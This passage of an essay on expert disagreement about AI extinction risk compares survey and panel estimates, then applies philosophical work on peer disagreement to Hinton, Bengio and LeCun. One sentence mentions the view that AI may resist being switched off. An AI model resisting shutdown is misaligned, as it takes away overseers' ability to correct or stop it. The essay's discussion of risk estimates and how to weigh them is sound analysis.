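| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, within 100 years | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
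| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. Before a public event at Harvard about AI's risks, attendees gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a question similar to the first version in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, though the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced since the survey.

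Wording can also mislead the people who run a panel. One of the institute's questions asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23 percent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed its report after readers complained. The share is not a probability, since an expert who expects 23 percent of panellists to say that progress was rapid may be almost certain that most will not.

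Researchers' views on policy may have changed more than their probability estimates. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35 percent of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey said that slower progress would make them most hopeful about humanity's future. The two surveys used different questions, and a researcher can want to slow down because of jobs or cyberattacks without expecting extinction. But the assumption that most researchers share Ng's or Jordan's view of the warnings is probably out of date.

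### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have studied what a person should do when someone equally well informed and careful disagrees with them. In a well-known example by David Christensen, two friends in a restaurant each work out in their heads each person's share of the bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Both are normally reliable, and neither has checked. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, since nothing except the disputed sum itself suggests that the other made the mistake. Philosophers call this conciliating. Adam Elga defended a similar position, that you should think yourself no more likely to be right than someone you considered your equal before the dispute.

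Thomas Kelly objected that conciliation ignores the quality of the reasoning. If one friend added the bill correctly and the other did not, the first still has better grounds for her answer after they disagree. She may move a little toward his answer, but she doesn't have to give it equal weight. Most defenders of conciliation also accept that it has limits. If the second friend had said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, she could reasonably conclude that he had made an arithmetic mistake and keep her own answer.

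LeCun treats the extinction warnings as too absurd to require any adjustment to his view, like a claim that one person's share of a bill is $450 when the whole bill is less than that. That would be reasonable if the mistake were as easy to see. But Hinton and Bengio know as much about neural networks as he does, and thousands of other researchers give a median estimate of 5 percent, so the warnings are much harder to explain as a slip. Bengio can't dismiss LeCun's dissent as a slip either, because so many researchers put the danger below 5 percent.

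Elga noticed that two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so each thinks the other wrong about the whole subject and doesn't regard the other as an equal on it to begin with. Field's two groups are in a similar position. Someone who sees AI as a tool and someone who expects it to resist being switched off will each think the other has misunderstood machines generally.

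Discussion does not reliably resolve such disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI work together to find out why. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Everyone may have reasoned carefully from different starting points, but at least one group must be far from the truth.

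Kelly's advice to hold firm is for people who have reasoned well, so it doesn't help an outsider who, unlike Hinton or LeCun, has not worked through the arguments. Such a person can only weigh the two camps, and needs to know whether the experts have already taken each other's views into account. Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate of the danger was above 50 percent, but that he gives 10 to 20 percent because he allows for the opinions of people who think it is smaller. Anyone who averages his public figure with LeCun's is therefore counting the dissenters twice.
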